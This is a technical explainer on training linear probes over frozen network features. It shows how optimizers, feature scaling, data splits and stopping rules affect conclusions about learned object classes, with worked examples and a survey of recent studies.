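# Linear decoders on frozen network features: how training and stopping rules affect whether a network is judged to have learned object classes

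## What a linear decoder is and which choices its training involves

A linear decoder, often called a linear probe, is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what can be read from that activity. In vision research, the input is an image and the question is usually whether some layer of the network separates object classes such as cats, dogs and ships. For many networks, researchers can't check this directly. Some networks learned from images without labels and have no output for "cat". Others have class outputs, but these don't show what the middle layers separate. Researchers therefore train a decoder on labelled images and score it on images that were not used in the training.

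The network learns first, and then its weights are frozen. The decoder learns afterwards, and the experimenter has to decide how to train it and when to stop.

### From features to a loss

An image passes through a network layer by layer, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations. Once the weights of a layer no longer change, its activations are called frozen features, because the same image always gives the same list. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, an early and influential paper on the method, computed the features of a large network once and stored them on disk. Reading stored features instead of running images through the network gave them 6,000 training examples a second rather than about 100, which made many passes through the data practical.

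The decoder takes a list of features, h, as input. It has a matrix W with one row of weights per class, and a list b with one constant per class. It computes a score for each class, z = Wh + b, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The decoder predicts the class with the highest probability.

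Suppose a layer has only two features and an image of a cat produces h = (2, 1). With the weights below, the cat score is 1.0 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.0, and the other rows work the same way.

| Class | Row of W | b | Score | Probability | Loss if this is the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0, −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.705 | 0.35 |
| Dog | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.259 | 1.35 |
| Ship | −1.0, 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.035 | 3.35 |

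The last column holds the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the true class. A decoder that gave each of the three classes a probability of one third would have a loss of ln 3, about 1.10, on every image. Training lowers the average loss over many images in small steps. For this cat image, a step adds 0.295 × h, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, to the cat row (0.295 is 1 − 0.705). It also subtracts 0.259 × h from the dog row and 0.035 × h from the ship row, each multiplied by the learning rate.

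Loss can fall without any change in accuracy. If every number in W and b doubles, the scores become 4, 2 and −2, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.879 and the loss drops from 0.35 to 0.13, but the prediction is still "cat". *Loss Functions*, a lecture for a University of Washington course (Krishna, 2026), notes that with a different loss, if some weights W bring the loss to zero, then 2W does too, so the data alone can't determine which to prefer. The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, so that training favours small weights unless larger ones fit the data noticeably better. The experimenter also has to choose the strength of this penalty.

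### Data splits and stopping rules

Careful studies divide their labelled images into three sets. The decoder learns its weights from the training set. The experimenter uses the validation set to choose settings, such as the strength of the penalty, or to choose when to stop training. The held-out test set supplies only the final score. It has to be separate from the validation set because a decoder chosen for its high score on one set of images tends to score lower on new ones. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of the hidden reasoning steps of a language model, uses all three sets. It trained each decoder for 100 passes through the data, kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, and reported that version's accuracy on the test set.

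The stopping rule is the condition that ends the decoder's training, and three kinds are common. A loss threshold ends training when the training loss falls below a chosen value. An epoch cap ends training after a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the training set, regardless of the decoder's performance. A patience rule ends training when performance on the validation set has not improved for a chosen number of epochs, called the patience.

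Patience exists because validation error usually has several local minima during training. *Early Stopping*, Prechelt's study of stopping rules for small multilayer networks, shows a real curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The first deep minimum comes around epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205, so a rule that stopped at the first rise would have missed the lowest. One of Prechelt's rules, a forerunner of patience, measures validation error every five epochs and stops once the error has risen at several successive measurements. The run then returns the weights that had the lowest validation error, rather than the last ones. None of Prechelt's rules guaranteed that training would end, so Prechelt also capped it at 3,000 epochs.

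A rule described as "early stopping" may depend on held-out data or only on training data. *Early stopping of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a documentation page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, describes both options for the same linear classifier. With the early-stopping setting on, the software holds back a fraction of the data and stops when the score on that fraction has failed to improve by a set tolerance for a set number of iterations. With the setting off, it uses only the training loss to decide when to stop. Repeating a study therefore requires knowing the setting, the tolerance and the number of iterations.

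None of these rules guarantees that the decoder has converged, meaning that further training would not materially change its predictions. A cap on training length can stop the run while the loss is still falling steeply, and a patience rule can stop it on a temporary plateau.

### Why researchers chose a linear classifier

Alain and Bengio ask why deeper layers of a network make better inputs for a classifier, even though no layer can hold more information about an image's class than the pixels do. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Their explanation separates the amount of information from how easy it is to use. In their example, a page of hexadecimal code contains more information than the small picture of a lion beside it, but only the picture would help a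 person who has to run from the lion.

A linear classifier suits measuring how easily object classes can be read from a network's features because it can only weight the features and add them up. Any more complicated combination must already exist in the features. Ordinary classification networks also use a linear classifier as their last layer, so a decoder on an earlier layer shows how well the network could classify if it ended there.

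Alain and Bengio's other reason for using a linear decoder is that the cross-entropy loss of a softmax decoder is convex in W and b, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. Runs that start from different random weights should reach the same loss if they train for long enough, and differences between layers then reflect the features rather than chance in the optimization. A decoder with hidden layers would lose this property, and they thought it premature to use one.

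The argument depends on training the decoder for "long enough", but they were relaxed about this condition. They define the decoder as if it were always at its optimum, then grant that in practice researchers will use a convenient approximation. They write that someone who finds the measurements useful for understanding a model should not worry too much about how close the decoders are to optimal. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted intuition about the layers of a model, and a rough reading is enough to show a large trend. The approximation is riskier when a study compares two networks that differ by a few percentage points, or concludes from a poor score that a network has not learned a class. Convexity guarantees that training can approach a best decoder, but a particular run may still be far from it after 40 epochs.

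Their best-known result is a large trend. They took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and trained a decoder on the input and on the output of each of its 16 blocks. To keep the decoders small, they pooled each channel (a map of one feature across the image) into a single number, so each decoder had one input per channel.

| Position in ResNet-50 | Channels | Decoder's validation error |
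|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94 falling to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87 falling to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77 falling to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41 falling to 0.31 |

A decoder on the input does little better than guessing, which gives an error of 0.999 with 1,000 classes, while a decoder on the last block is right more than two-thirds of the time. Part of the drop in error could come from the growing number of features, since a decoder with 2,048 inputs has eight times as many weights as one with 256. But the error also falls within each group of blocks, where the number of features stays the same. From block 8 to block 13, it falls from 0.77 to 0.51 with 1,024 channels throughout. Depth itself therefore matters, although the table does not show how much of the drop it accounts for.

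A decoder can also have too many input features. The first layers of Inception v3, another network in the same paper, have a few million features each, and Alain and Bengio warn that a decoder with that many inputs may overfit, which would make its results meaningless. For this network, they kept 1,000 randomly chosen features per layer and admitted that no simple choice was fair to layers of very different sizes.

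### One recipe in full

An example from computational neuroscience shows how many decisions a single decoder can involve. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) built CORnet-S, a network with four areas that correspond to stages of the primate visual system. The last area represents inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neural activity carries information about object category. Activity in CORnet-S unfolds over time, and the researchers wanted to know whether an image's category becomes decodable from the network at about the same time as it does from a monkey's IT.

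They used 1,318 grayscale images and divided the period from 70 to 250 milliseconds into 10-millisecond bins. For each bin, they trained a new linear decoder with a softmax on 90% of the images and used it to predict the object category of the remaining 10%. They subtracted each input feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation (z-scoring) so that features with large values wouldn't dominate. They set the starting weights randomly using Xavier initialization, a standard scheme. The loss was cross-entropy with an L2 penalty of strength 0.463, the learning rate was 0.0001, and the batch size was 64 images. Training ran for at most 40 epochs and stopped sooner if the loss fell below 0.0001.

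Ninety percent of 1,318 images is about 1,186, which makes 19 batches per epoch, so the cap allows about 760 steps. The cross-entropy threshold of 0.0001 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999 for the right class. In the cat example above, W and b would have to grow about ninefold to reach that probability, though the prediction would stay the same. The L2 penalty also pushes the weights towards zero. Whether a run ends at the threshold or at the cap therefore depends on the features, and two layers with the same written recipe may get different amounts of training. The recipe mentions no validation set, so the loss is presumably measured on the training images.

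Kubilius and colleagues then converted the decoder's predictions into d′, a measure of discrimination that takes false alarms into account. They defined the object solution time for each image as the millisecond at which its d′ crossed a threshold set by the monkeys' performance. If an image never crossed the threshold, in the network or in the recordings, they left it out. The solution times of CORnet-S correlated with those of the monkeys at 0.25, and networks without recurrence, which cannot produce a time course, scored 0. In this design, a decoder that had trained too little could delay the solution times and change which images entered the correlation, as well as lower the score.

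The same paper contains two other classifiers on frozen features. To compare the network's errors with human errors, the researchers fitted a 24-way logistic regression to 2,160 images and applied it to 240 others. To test transfer to CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, they used a different optimizer, tried ten values of the penalty setting and kept the best. All three classifiers are linear decoders, and a reader could not tell from an accuracy figure alone which one produced it.

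### Four claims that one score may seem to support

When a decoder scores well on held-out images, writers often say that the network "has learned" or "represents" the classes. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, explicitly states that if a decoder trained for 10 epochs reaches a test accuracy at or near 100%, the model has formed a clear and stable representation of the information at that layer. Such a statement can contain up to four claims, each needing different evidence.

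The weakest claim is that the features contain information about the classes. A score well above chance on properly held-out images is good evidence for it, since features unrelated to the labels would not help with new images. The claim is modest because the pixels contain that information too. A poor score is much harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing networks, gives two explanations for low accuracy: the information is absent, or the decoder is not expressive enough to extract it. The decoder may also not have finished training.

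*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines linear representation for a particular model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs. A feature is linearly represented if there exist weights W and a bias b for which the expected loss stays within a stated tolerance. Training a decoder finds only one W and b, using one run and one stopping rule. If the decoder does well on new images, a good linear readout exists, but if it does badly, there may still be a better one that the run did not reach.

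Features can contain information that a linear decoder cannot read. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear decoders were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but accuracy rose to 99% when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Knowing whose turn it is makes it possible to convert one labelling into the other, but the conversion flips with every move, so a weighted sum cannot perform it. Information that is linearly readable may also account for little of the variation in the features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) decoded the positions of objects from DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. Their linear readout explained 88% of the variation in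 position, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the features.

A linear decoder uses only the finished network's features, so it cannot by itself show that training put the classes there. A network with random weights can also yield features that a linear decoder reads well. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that with enough random features, almost any smooth quantity becomes linearly readable. Claiming that "the model has formed a representation" therefore requires comparing the trained network with the same architecture before training.

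The last claim is that the network uses the class information. Lee and colleagues separate the path from the input to the features, which a decoder examines, from the path from the features to the output, which it leaves out. Features may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls leftover information, which earlier processing produced and no later step uses. Suppose a decoder can read "dog" from a layer of a network trained to classify scenes as indoor or outdoor. The network's answers may still be the same with or without that information. To find out whether the network uses it, an experimenter has to change the features and observe whether the output changes accordingly. Training the decoder longer cannot replace that experiment, because the decoder's weights do not affect the network's output.

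## How published studies stop and score their decoders

Researchers vary widely in how long they train a linear decoder and how they decide when to stop. Across nine studies from 2025 and 2026, training length ranged from 10 epochs to a cap of 500, and two studies with the same optimizer used learning rates that differed by a factor of 1,000. Six of the nine give these settings only in an appendix or supplement.

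### Fixed lengths and early stopping

The simplest stopping rule is to train for a fixed number of epochs. This is the convention in self-supervised vision research, where networks learn from unlabelled images. The paper on SimCLR, an influential method from 2020, trained its ImageNet decoder for 90 epochs, and the paper on VICReg, a later method, used 100.

Recent work uses similar numbers. Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) compared two losses for training such networks in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* and trained every decoder for 100 epochs. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026), which covers image collections where some classes are much rarer than others, also used 100 epochs. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) used the same number for decoders that read motion from video features.

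Two other studies trained their decoders for a shorter fixed period of 20 epochs. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits in different orders, then used decoders to test whether the digits were equally readable from both. Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*, tested whether a network's features reveal which institution a tissue slide came from, since a network could use that as a shortcut in diagnosis.

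*IConE* (2026) introduces a self-supervised method and tests it on medical images. It trains its decoders with L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses the whole training set for each step and estimates the curvature of the loss, so training is measured in iterations rather than epochs. The limit was 1,000 iterations, but the software stops sooner if the slope of the loss is close to zero, which is a rough test of convergence. The recipe does not include the number of runs that reached the limit. The decoders use the software's default L2 penalty, whereas the CORnet-S researchers tuned theirs when they tested transfer to CIFAR-100.

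Early stopping on validation data is the main alternative. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, studied how training changes the geometry of a network's features. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then decoded the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which are different from those in CIFAR-10. They trained the decoders for at most 50 epochs, with a patience of 3 on validation loss. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, gave hospital records to frozen language models and decoded seven diagnosis categories. They also trained for at most 50 epochs, but used a patience of 10 on validation accuracy.

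These two rules can stop the same run at different times, because loss can rise while accuracy holds steady or improves. Liu and colleagues kept the decoder with the highest validation accuracy. Chou and colleagues describe when training ends but not whether they scored the last weights or the best ones. Prechelt's early-stopping rule specifies which weights to use.

*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) used two training recipes to re-examine a claim about networks that detect seizures in EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The fixed recipe ran for 10 epochs. The tuned recipe tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, much like an L2 penalty), with up to 500 epochs and early stopping.

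In the table, SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step after each batch of examples. Adam and AdamW also adjust the step size for each weight. "Not given" means the description of the decoder's training omits the item, which may still appear in the code or elsewhere in the paper.

| Study | Optimizer and learning rate | Epochs and stopping rule | Feature scaling | Data for the score |
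|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues | Adam, 0.0003 | 100, fixed | Not given | Test images |
| *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* | SGD, 0.1, falling along a cosine curve | 100, fixed | None for CIFAR; unit length for ImageNet | Test images; official validation images for iNaturalist |
| *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* | SGD, 16 rates from 0.00001 to 0.5, adjusted for batch size | 100, evaluated after each | Not given | Not given |
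| *IConE* | L-BFGS, no fixed rate | At most 1,000 iterations | Standardized | Held-out part of each data subset |
| Mutlu | SGD, 0.01 | 20, fixed | Not given | Test images |
| Sildnes and colleagues | Adam, rate not given | 20, fixed | Not given | Test tiles, averaged over three splits |
| Chou and colleagues | Adam, 0.1, falling during training | Cap of 50, patience 3 on validation loss | Not given | CIFAR-100, split not given |
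| Liu and colleagues | Adam, 0.0001 | Cap of 50, patience 10 on validation accuracy | Not given | Test admissions, scored once |
| Johny and Sankoorikal, fixed recipe | AdamW, 0.0004 | 10, scored at the best validation epoch | Raw or standardized | Held-out patients |
| Johny and Sankoorikal, tuned recipe | 30 combinations of rate and weight decay | Cap of 500, early stopping on validation data | Raw and standardized | Held-out patients |
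| Kubilius and colleagues (CORnet-S) | 0.0001 | Cap of 40, or training loss below 0.0001 | Standardized | Held-out 10% of images |

Only the CORnet-S recipe, from 2019, has a loss threshold.

### Why epoch counts are hard to compare

The number of steps in an epoch depends on the training set size and the batch size. Erol and colleagues trained their decoders on 80% of the labelled training images in batches of 256, so 100 epochs take about 15,700 steps on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and about 1,600 on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images. Chou and colleagues give no batch size for their decoders, so readers cannot calculate how many steps their cap allows.

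Mutlu trained decoders on 25, 50, 100 or 500 examples of each digit, always for 20 epochs with a batch size of 128. Decoder accuracy differed between the two training orders by 1.0 percentage point with 25 examples per digit, but by only 0.09 with 500. Mutlu concludes that the networks hold almost the same class information, but that decoding it from one of them may take fewer labelled examples. However, the decoders with the smallest training set also trained for only about 40 steps, compared with about 800 for those with the largest. Part of the difference at 25 examples could therefore arise because decoders learn faster from one network's features. Training all the decoders for the same number of steps would separate the two explanations.

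Different learning rates also make epoch counts harder to compare. Chou and colleagues started Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, while Liu and colleagues used 0.0001. In the early steps, Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, so 50 epochs at the higher rate can move the weights much further than 50 epochs at the lower one.

Feature scaling has a similar effect under SGD. In the cat example, a step changed the cat row by the learning rate × 0.295 × h. Ignoring the constant b, this changed the cat score for that image by the learning rate × 0.295 × the squared length of h. Doubling every feature quadruples this change in score. Two networks whose features differ only in size can train at different speeds under the same written recipe, so the six "not given" entries for scaling are an obstacle to repeating the work.

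### Which data and which measure produce the score

Unlike early stopping, training for a fixed length needs no validation data to end the run. Researchers still need validation data to compare several settings. Erol and colleagues set aside 20% of the labelled training images for this purpose, chose settings on them and reported accuracy on the test images. They also trained five decoders for each network and averaged the results to reduce the influence of a lucky starting point or batch order.

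*Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* uses 16 learning rates and evaluates after each of 100 epochs, which produces 1,600 scores per dataset. The appendix on decoder training does not specify which data the researchers used to choose the reported score. If they used the test data, that score is probably too high.

Studies of people need a further precaution because recordings from one person resemble each other. If the same person appears in both the training and test data, a decoder can score well by recognizing that person. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by testing decoders on people left out of training. It either holds out one person at a time until everyone has been tested, which is called leave-one-subject-out scoring, or divides the people into five groups and holds out one group at a time. Where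 a dataset had no patient identifiers, the study divided it by recording instead.

The same decoder can score differently on the same test data depending on the measure. The main decoder in the study by Liu and colleagues assigned 88.9% of test admissions to the right category. Its score rises to 91.8% if confusing certain related heart and kidney diagnoses counts as correct, and falls to 81.7% under balanced accuracy, which weights all seven categories equally, however rare they are. *IConE* reports only balanced accuracy because its classes are unequal in size.

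### How often researchers justify the stopping point

In describing their training recipes, seven of the nine recent studies state a length or cap but give no reason for it and show no loss curve for the decoder. The other two, by Sildnes and colleagues and by Johny and Sankoorikal, offer some evidence that training was long enough. Nine studies are too few to estimate how common the omission is, and researchers may have made checks they did not report. A conclusion may also be right without a stated justification, since a decoder stopped at epoch 20 may have converged by epoch 5. Comparing recipes can show that practice varies and that readers often lack the information to judge convergence, but finding out whether a result would change requires retraining the decoders.

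Liu and colleagues used identical settings across models, layers and inputs, and argue that differences in score therefore reflect the features rather than the tuning of the decoder. Identical settings prevent a researcher from favouring one model by tuning its decoder more carefully, but they don't bring every decoder equally close to its optimum. Liu and colleagues partly tested this by training nine decoders on one model's features, with three learning rates and three random seeds. The learning rates spanned only a factor of four, and the training cap stayed at 50 epochs.

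To compare features fairly, Johny and Sankoorikal gave each set the same search budget and used validation data to choose its settings, so the final learning rates and training lengths could differ between sets. They also extended their search from 16 combinations and 200 epochs to 30 combinations and 500 epochs, and reported the earlier version as a check. Tuning each set separately is more convincing than using a shared fixed recipe when the features differ in scale, although it takes more compute and the results still depend on the range of settings searched.

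Whether decoders have finished training matters most when the differences between networks are small. Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, compared networks by decoding classes from 11 image datasets. Four training losses within the same framework gave average accuracies between 68.5% and 69.1%. Slightly incomplete training of some decoders could produce or hide a gap of that size, so checking for convergence would make the ranking more reliable.

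Even a complete description of the method may not match what the researchers ran. Johny and Sankoorikal examined the code released with Dani and Liebe's (2026) seizure-detection study. The paper describes a linear classifier on the network's features, but the code used a classifier with hidden layers by default. For one network, that classifier had 64.4 million parameters. The code also left dropout on in that network while the decoder trained. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero, so the same recording gave different features on each pass even though the network's weights were frozen.

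Sildnes and colleagues are the most open about the lack of guidance, writing that they "have not found any literature that discusses how many epochs are needed". They report that accuracy generally did not improve after 20 epochs, but caution that the learning rate, the optimizer and other settings could affect this. An earlier pathology study used five epochs on a much larger collection of slides.

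Decoders identified the institution, out of five, for 63.2% of tiles using features from Phikon-v2, a large pathology network, and for 34% using features from a smaller network that the researchers had trained themselves. The researchers suggest that the smaller network may carry much less information about the institution. A loss curve for each decoder would help rule out the possibility that one learned more slowly. Each epoch on 67,655 tiles took 0.34 seconds, so training for another 20 epochs would have added only about seven seconds.

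## How the stopping rule shapes a linear decoder

A linear decoder trained with plain gradient descent first learns to use the features that vary most from image to image, and it may need thousands of epochs to learn to use those that vary little. If the class information lies in the features that vary little, stopping training early will make the decoder miss it, even though the network has separated the classes well.

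### Why low-variance directions come last

The simplest case has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It uses squared loss instead of cross-entropy because the equations then have an exact solution. The decoder computes a score w·x, the weighted sum of the features x, and predicts the class from its sign. Training minimizes half the average of (y − w·x)². If every feature has a mean of zero, the decoder needs no constant b.

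Features usually correlate with each other, which makes their weights hard to follow separately. It helps to rotate the axes of feature space so that the data are uncorrelated along the new axes, which statisticians call principal directions. Take one principal direction along which the data have variance λ, and let c be the average product of the data's position along it and the label. The slope of the loss for the weight w on this direction is λw − c. The slope is zero at the best weight, w* = c/λ. With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent gives

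w_{t+1} = w_t − η(λw_t − c).

Subtracting both sides from w* shows what happens to the remaining gap:

w* − w_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)(w* − w_t).

Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ. After t steps, a decoder that starts with zero weights has therefore reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t of the best weight. When ηλ is small, this is very close to 1 − exp(−ηλt). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) derive both expressions in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, the second by letting the step size approach zero.

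Fitting 95% of the best weight along a direction takes about 3/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the variance of the features along that direction. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as long. A higher learning rate speeds up every direction, but training diverges if η exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance. Even at that limit, the slowest direction needs about 1.5 times as many steps as the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. That ratio can be very large in a network with thousands of correlated features.

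Slow directions matter because a network can store something it has learned well in a direction with little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs in two ways, one based on a simple linear feature of the input and the other on a complicated nonlinear one. The network made no errors on held-out data in either task, and its last layer computed both answers linearly from the layer before. In that earlier layer, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. If each feature lay along a single direction, a decoder trained by gradient descent would need about ten times as many steps to learn the hard one, even though the network computed both equally well.

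*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes the gap partly to the order of learning, because the gap shrank when the network learned the hard feature first. Hard features can also be computed in more ways, which spreads their variance over more directions. The original experiments used small networks and artificial inputs, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers.

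### A worked example

Suppose a network layer has two features:

- x1 = y + noise with a standard deviation of 3
- x2 = 0.1y + noise with a standard deviation of 0.02

The two classes are equally common. The first feature is large but barely separates the classes, and a decoder that used it alone would be right 63% of the time. The second feature, x2, is small but separates the classes almost perfectly, because each class average lies five standard deviations from the boundary. A good decoder should rely almost entirely on x2.

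The variance of x1 is 1 + 9 = 10, the variance of x2 is 0.01 + 0.0004 = 0.0104, and their covariance is 0.1. The principal directions nearly coincide with the two features and have variances of 10.001 and 0.0094. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one full-batch step per epoch, the decoder fits the first direction almost completely in one step, because the learning rate times the variance is about 1. In the second direction, each step closes only 0.094% of the remaining gap.

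| Epochs | Share of the slow direction fitted | Training loss | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.449 | 63% |
| 40 | 3.7% | 0.419 | 68% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 0.376 | 74% |
| 500 | 37.5% | 0.187 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 0.085 | 99.99% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 0.019 | Nearly 100% |

These figures assume a training set so large that sampling error disappears. The accuracies follow from the weights, which at epoch 40 are 0.0965 on x1 and 0.354 on x2. For images of class +1, the average score is 0.0965 + 0.354 × 0.1 = 0.132. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.290, nearly all of it from x1. The average is 0.456 standard deviations above zero, so under a normal distribution 67.6% of these scores fall on the correct side.

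A researcher could easily mistake this run for a finished one, because the loss falls by only about 0.0008 per epoch after the first epoch and the curve looks flat. A rule that required an improvement of at least 0.001 per epoch, with a patience of 5, would stop the run at an accuracy of about 64%.

Standardizing the features greatly improves the result without changing the information they hold. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation gives both a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.31, so the principal variances are 1.31 and 0.69. The same decoder, with the same learning rate, now reaches 99.9% after one epoch and nearly 100% after 40. A researcher who used the raw features and a cap of 40 epochs would report 68% and might conclude that the network had barely learned the classes.

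Standardization does not always solve the problem, because it equalizes the variances of the features but not of the principal directions. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.99, the principal variances are 1.99 and 0.01. The smaller variance is along the difference between the features, so a decoder that needs this difference will still learn slowly.

Results on real image networks also depend on how the decoder is trained. In *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) took networks that had learned from ImageNet without labels and trained decoders on each using the recipes published for the others. Features from one network, MoCo v3, scored 73.2% with their own recipe, which has a learning rate of 3, but 47.8% with the recipe for another network, DINO, which has a learning rate of 0.001.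 The score rose to 73.1% when the researchers added batch normalization to the DINO recipe, standardizing each feature over the current batch. The same change raised the score of a third network, MAE, from 32.3% to 67.4%. The score of a network trained with labels varied by less than a percentage point across the recipes.

The recovery is strong evidence that the low scores came from the decoder's training and not from missing class information. It is less certain that the cause is the same as in the worked example. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that features from MoCo v3 and MAE were spread more widely than those of the other networks, so the cause cannot be that their features were small overall. The features that carried the classes could still have been small compared with a few very large ones.

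### Early stopping as a hidden penalty

Stopping early has much the same effect as an L2 penalty. Ridge regression adds (α/2) × the sum of squared weights to half the mean squared error. Along a direction with variance λ, this reduces the best weight from c/λ to c/(λ + α), which is λ/(λ + α) of its original value. Like early stopping, the penalty therefore shrinks the weights most in low-variance directions.

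Ali and colleagues match early stopping to ridge regression by setting the ridge penalty to α = 1/(ηt), so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. In the worked example, 40 epochs correspond to a penalty of 0.25, and early stopping fits 3.7% of the slow direction while ridge fits 3.6%. The gap is larger after 500 epochs (37.5% versus 32.0%) and after 5,000 (99.1% versus 82.5%).

Ali and colleagues proved that, for training with infinitely small steps, the expected squared distance between the decoder's weights and the true weights is at most 1.69 times its value under ridge regression with the matching penalty. This bound holds at every stopping time and for any set of features. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio never exceeded 1.22, and the lowest errors of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

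Later papers favor different methods when each is at its best. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that gradient descent's error is always within a constant factor of ridge's, while ridge can do far worse on some problems even with the ideal penalty. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) describes a setting in which ridge with a well-chosen penalty comes close to the best possible error, but ideally timed early stopping does not. The results are compatible because gradient descent can have modestly higher error than ridge and still be within a constant factor of it.

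The match is looser for the cross-entropy loss that most decoders use. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared the weights after t small steps with the weights under a penalty of 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss, the two sets of weights point within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415. This range is wide, but limiting the number of training steps still acts as a penalty on the weights, even when the recipe includes none.

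In the CORnet-S recipe, the cap on training steps could constrain the weights more than the explicit penalty of 0.463 does. With plain gradient steps, about 760 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 would act roughly like a penalty of 1/(760 × 0.0001), or about 13. An optimizer such as Adam would move the weights further, so the cap's effect would be weaker.

Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *geo-eval-harness* that any fixed penalty strength favours some networks over others. They trained decoders on features from five networks that analyse satellite images, using 41 penalty strengths for each network on five datasets. Test accuracy varied by between 11.7 and 38.5 percentage points across the strengths. The best strength for one network was typically about 400 times the best for another, and the software's default lowered accuracy by up to 7.8 points. A shared epoch cap probably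 also favours some networks, because it acts like a shared penalty.

### Why cross-entropy never finishes on separable data

The weights settle at definite values with squared loss, but with cross-entropy they do so only if the classes overlap or training penalizes large weights. Without a penalty, if a flat boundary separates the training classes without error, scaling up the weights can always lower the cross-entropy further, so training has no end point.

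A simple example is a decoder with one weight w and one feature, which equals +a for one class and −a for the other. The margin m = aw is positive when the decoder favours the correct class. The two-class cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−m), so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η raises m by ηa²/(1 + e^m), which shrinks as m grows. Adding up t steps gives e^m ≈ ηa²t for large t. The margin therefore grows like ln t, while the loss falls roughly as 1/(ηa²t).

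Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same happens with any number of features. The weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which defines the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Gradient descent moves towards it because each example pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^−m. As the margins grow, the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate every step. Soudry and colleagues proved a matching result for the softmax decoders used with more than two classes.

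The direction settles far more slowly than the loss falls. Because the main term grows like log t and the remainder doesn't grow, the error in direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that error means squaring the number of steps, from 100 to 10,000 and then to 100 million. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that late in training the weights mostly get longer while their direction slowly rotates. The slowness comes partly from the fixed step size. For a closely related loss, Nacson, Lee and colleagues showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that increasing the step size as the slope vanishes improves the rate to log t/√t.

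A tiny training loss is therefore poor evidence that the decoder's boundary has stopped moving. However, a small further rotation may change few predictions or none.

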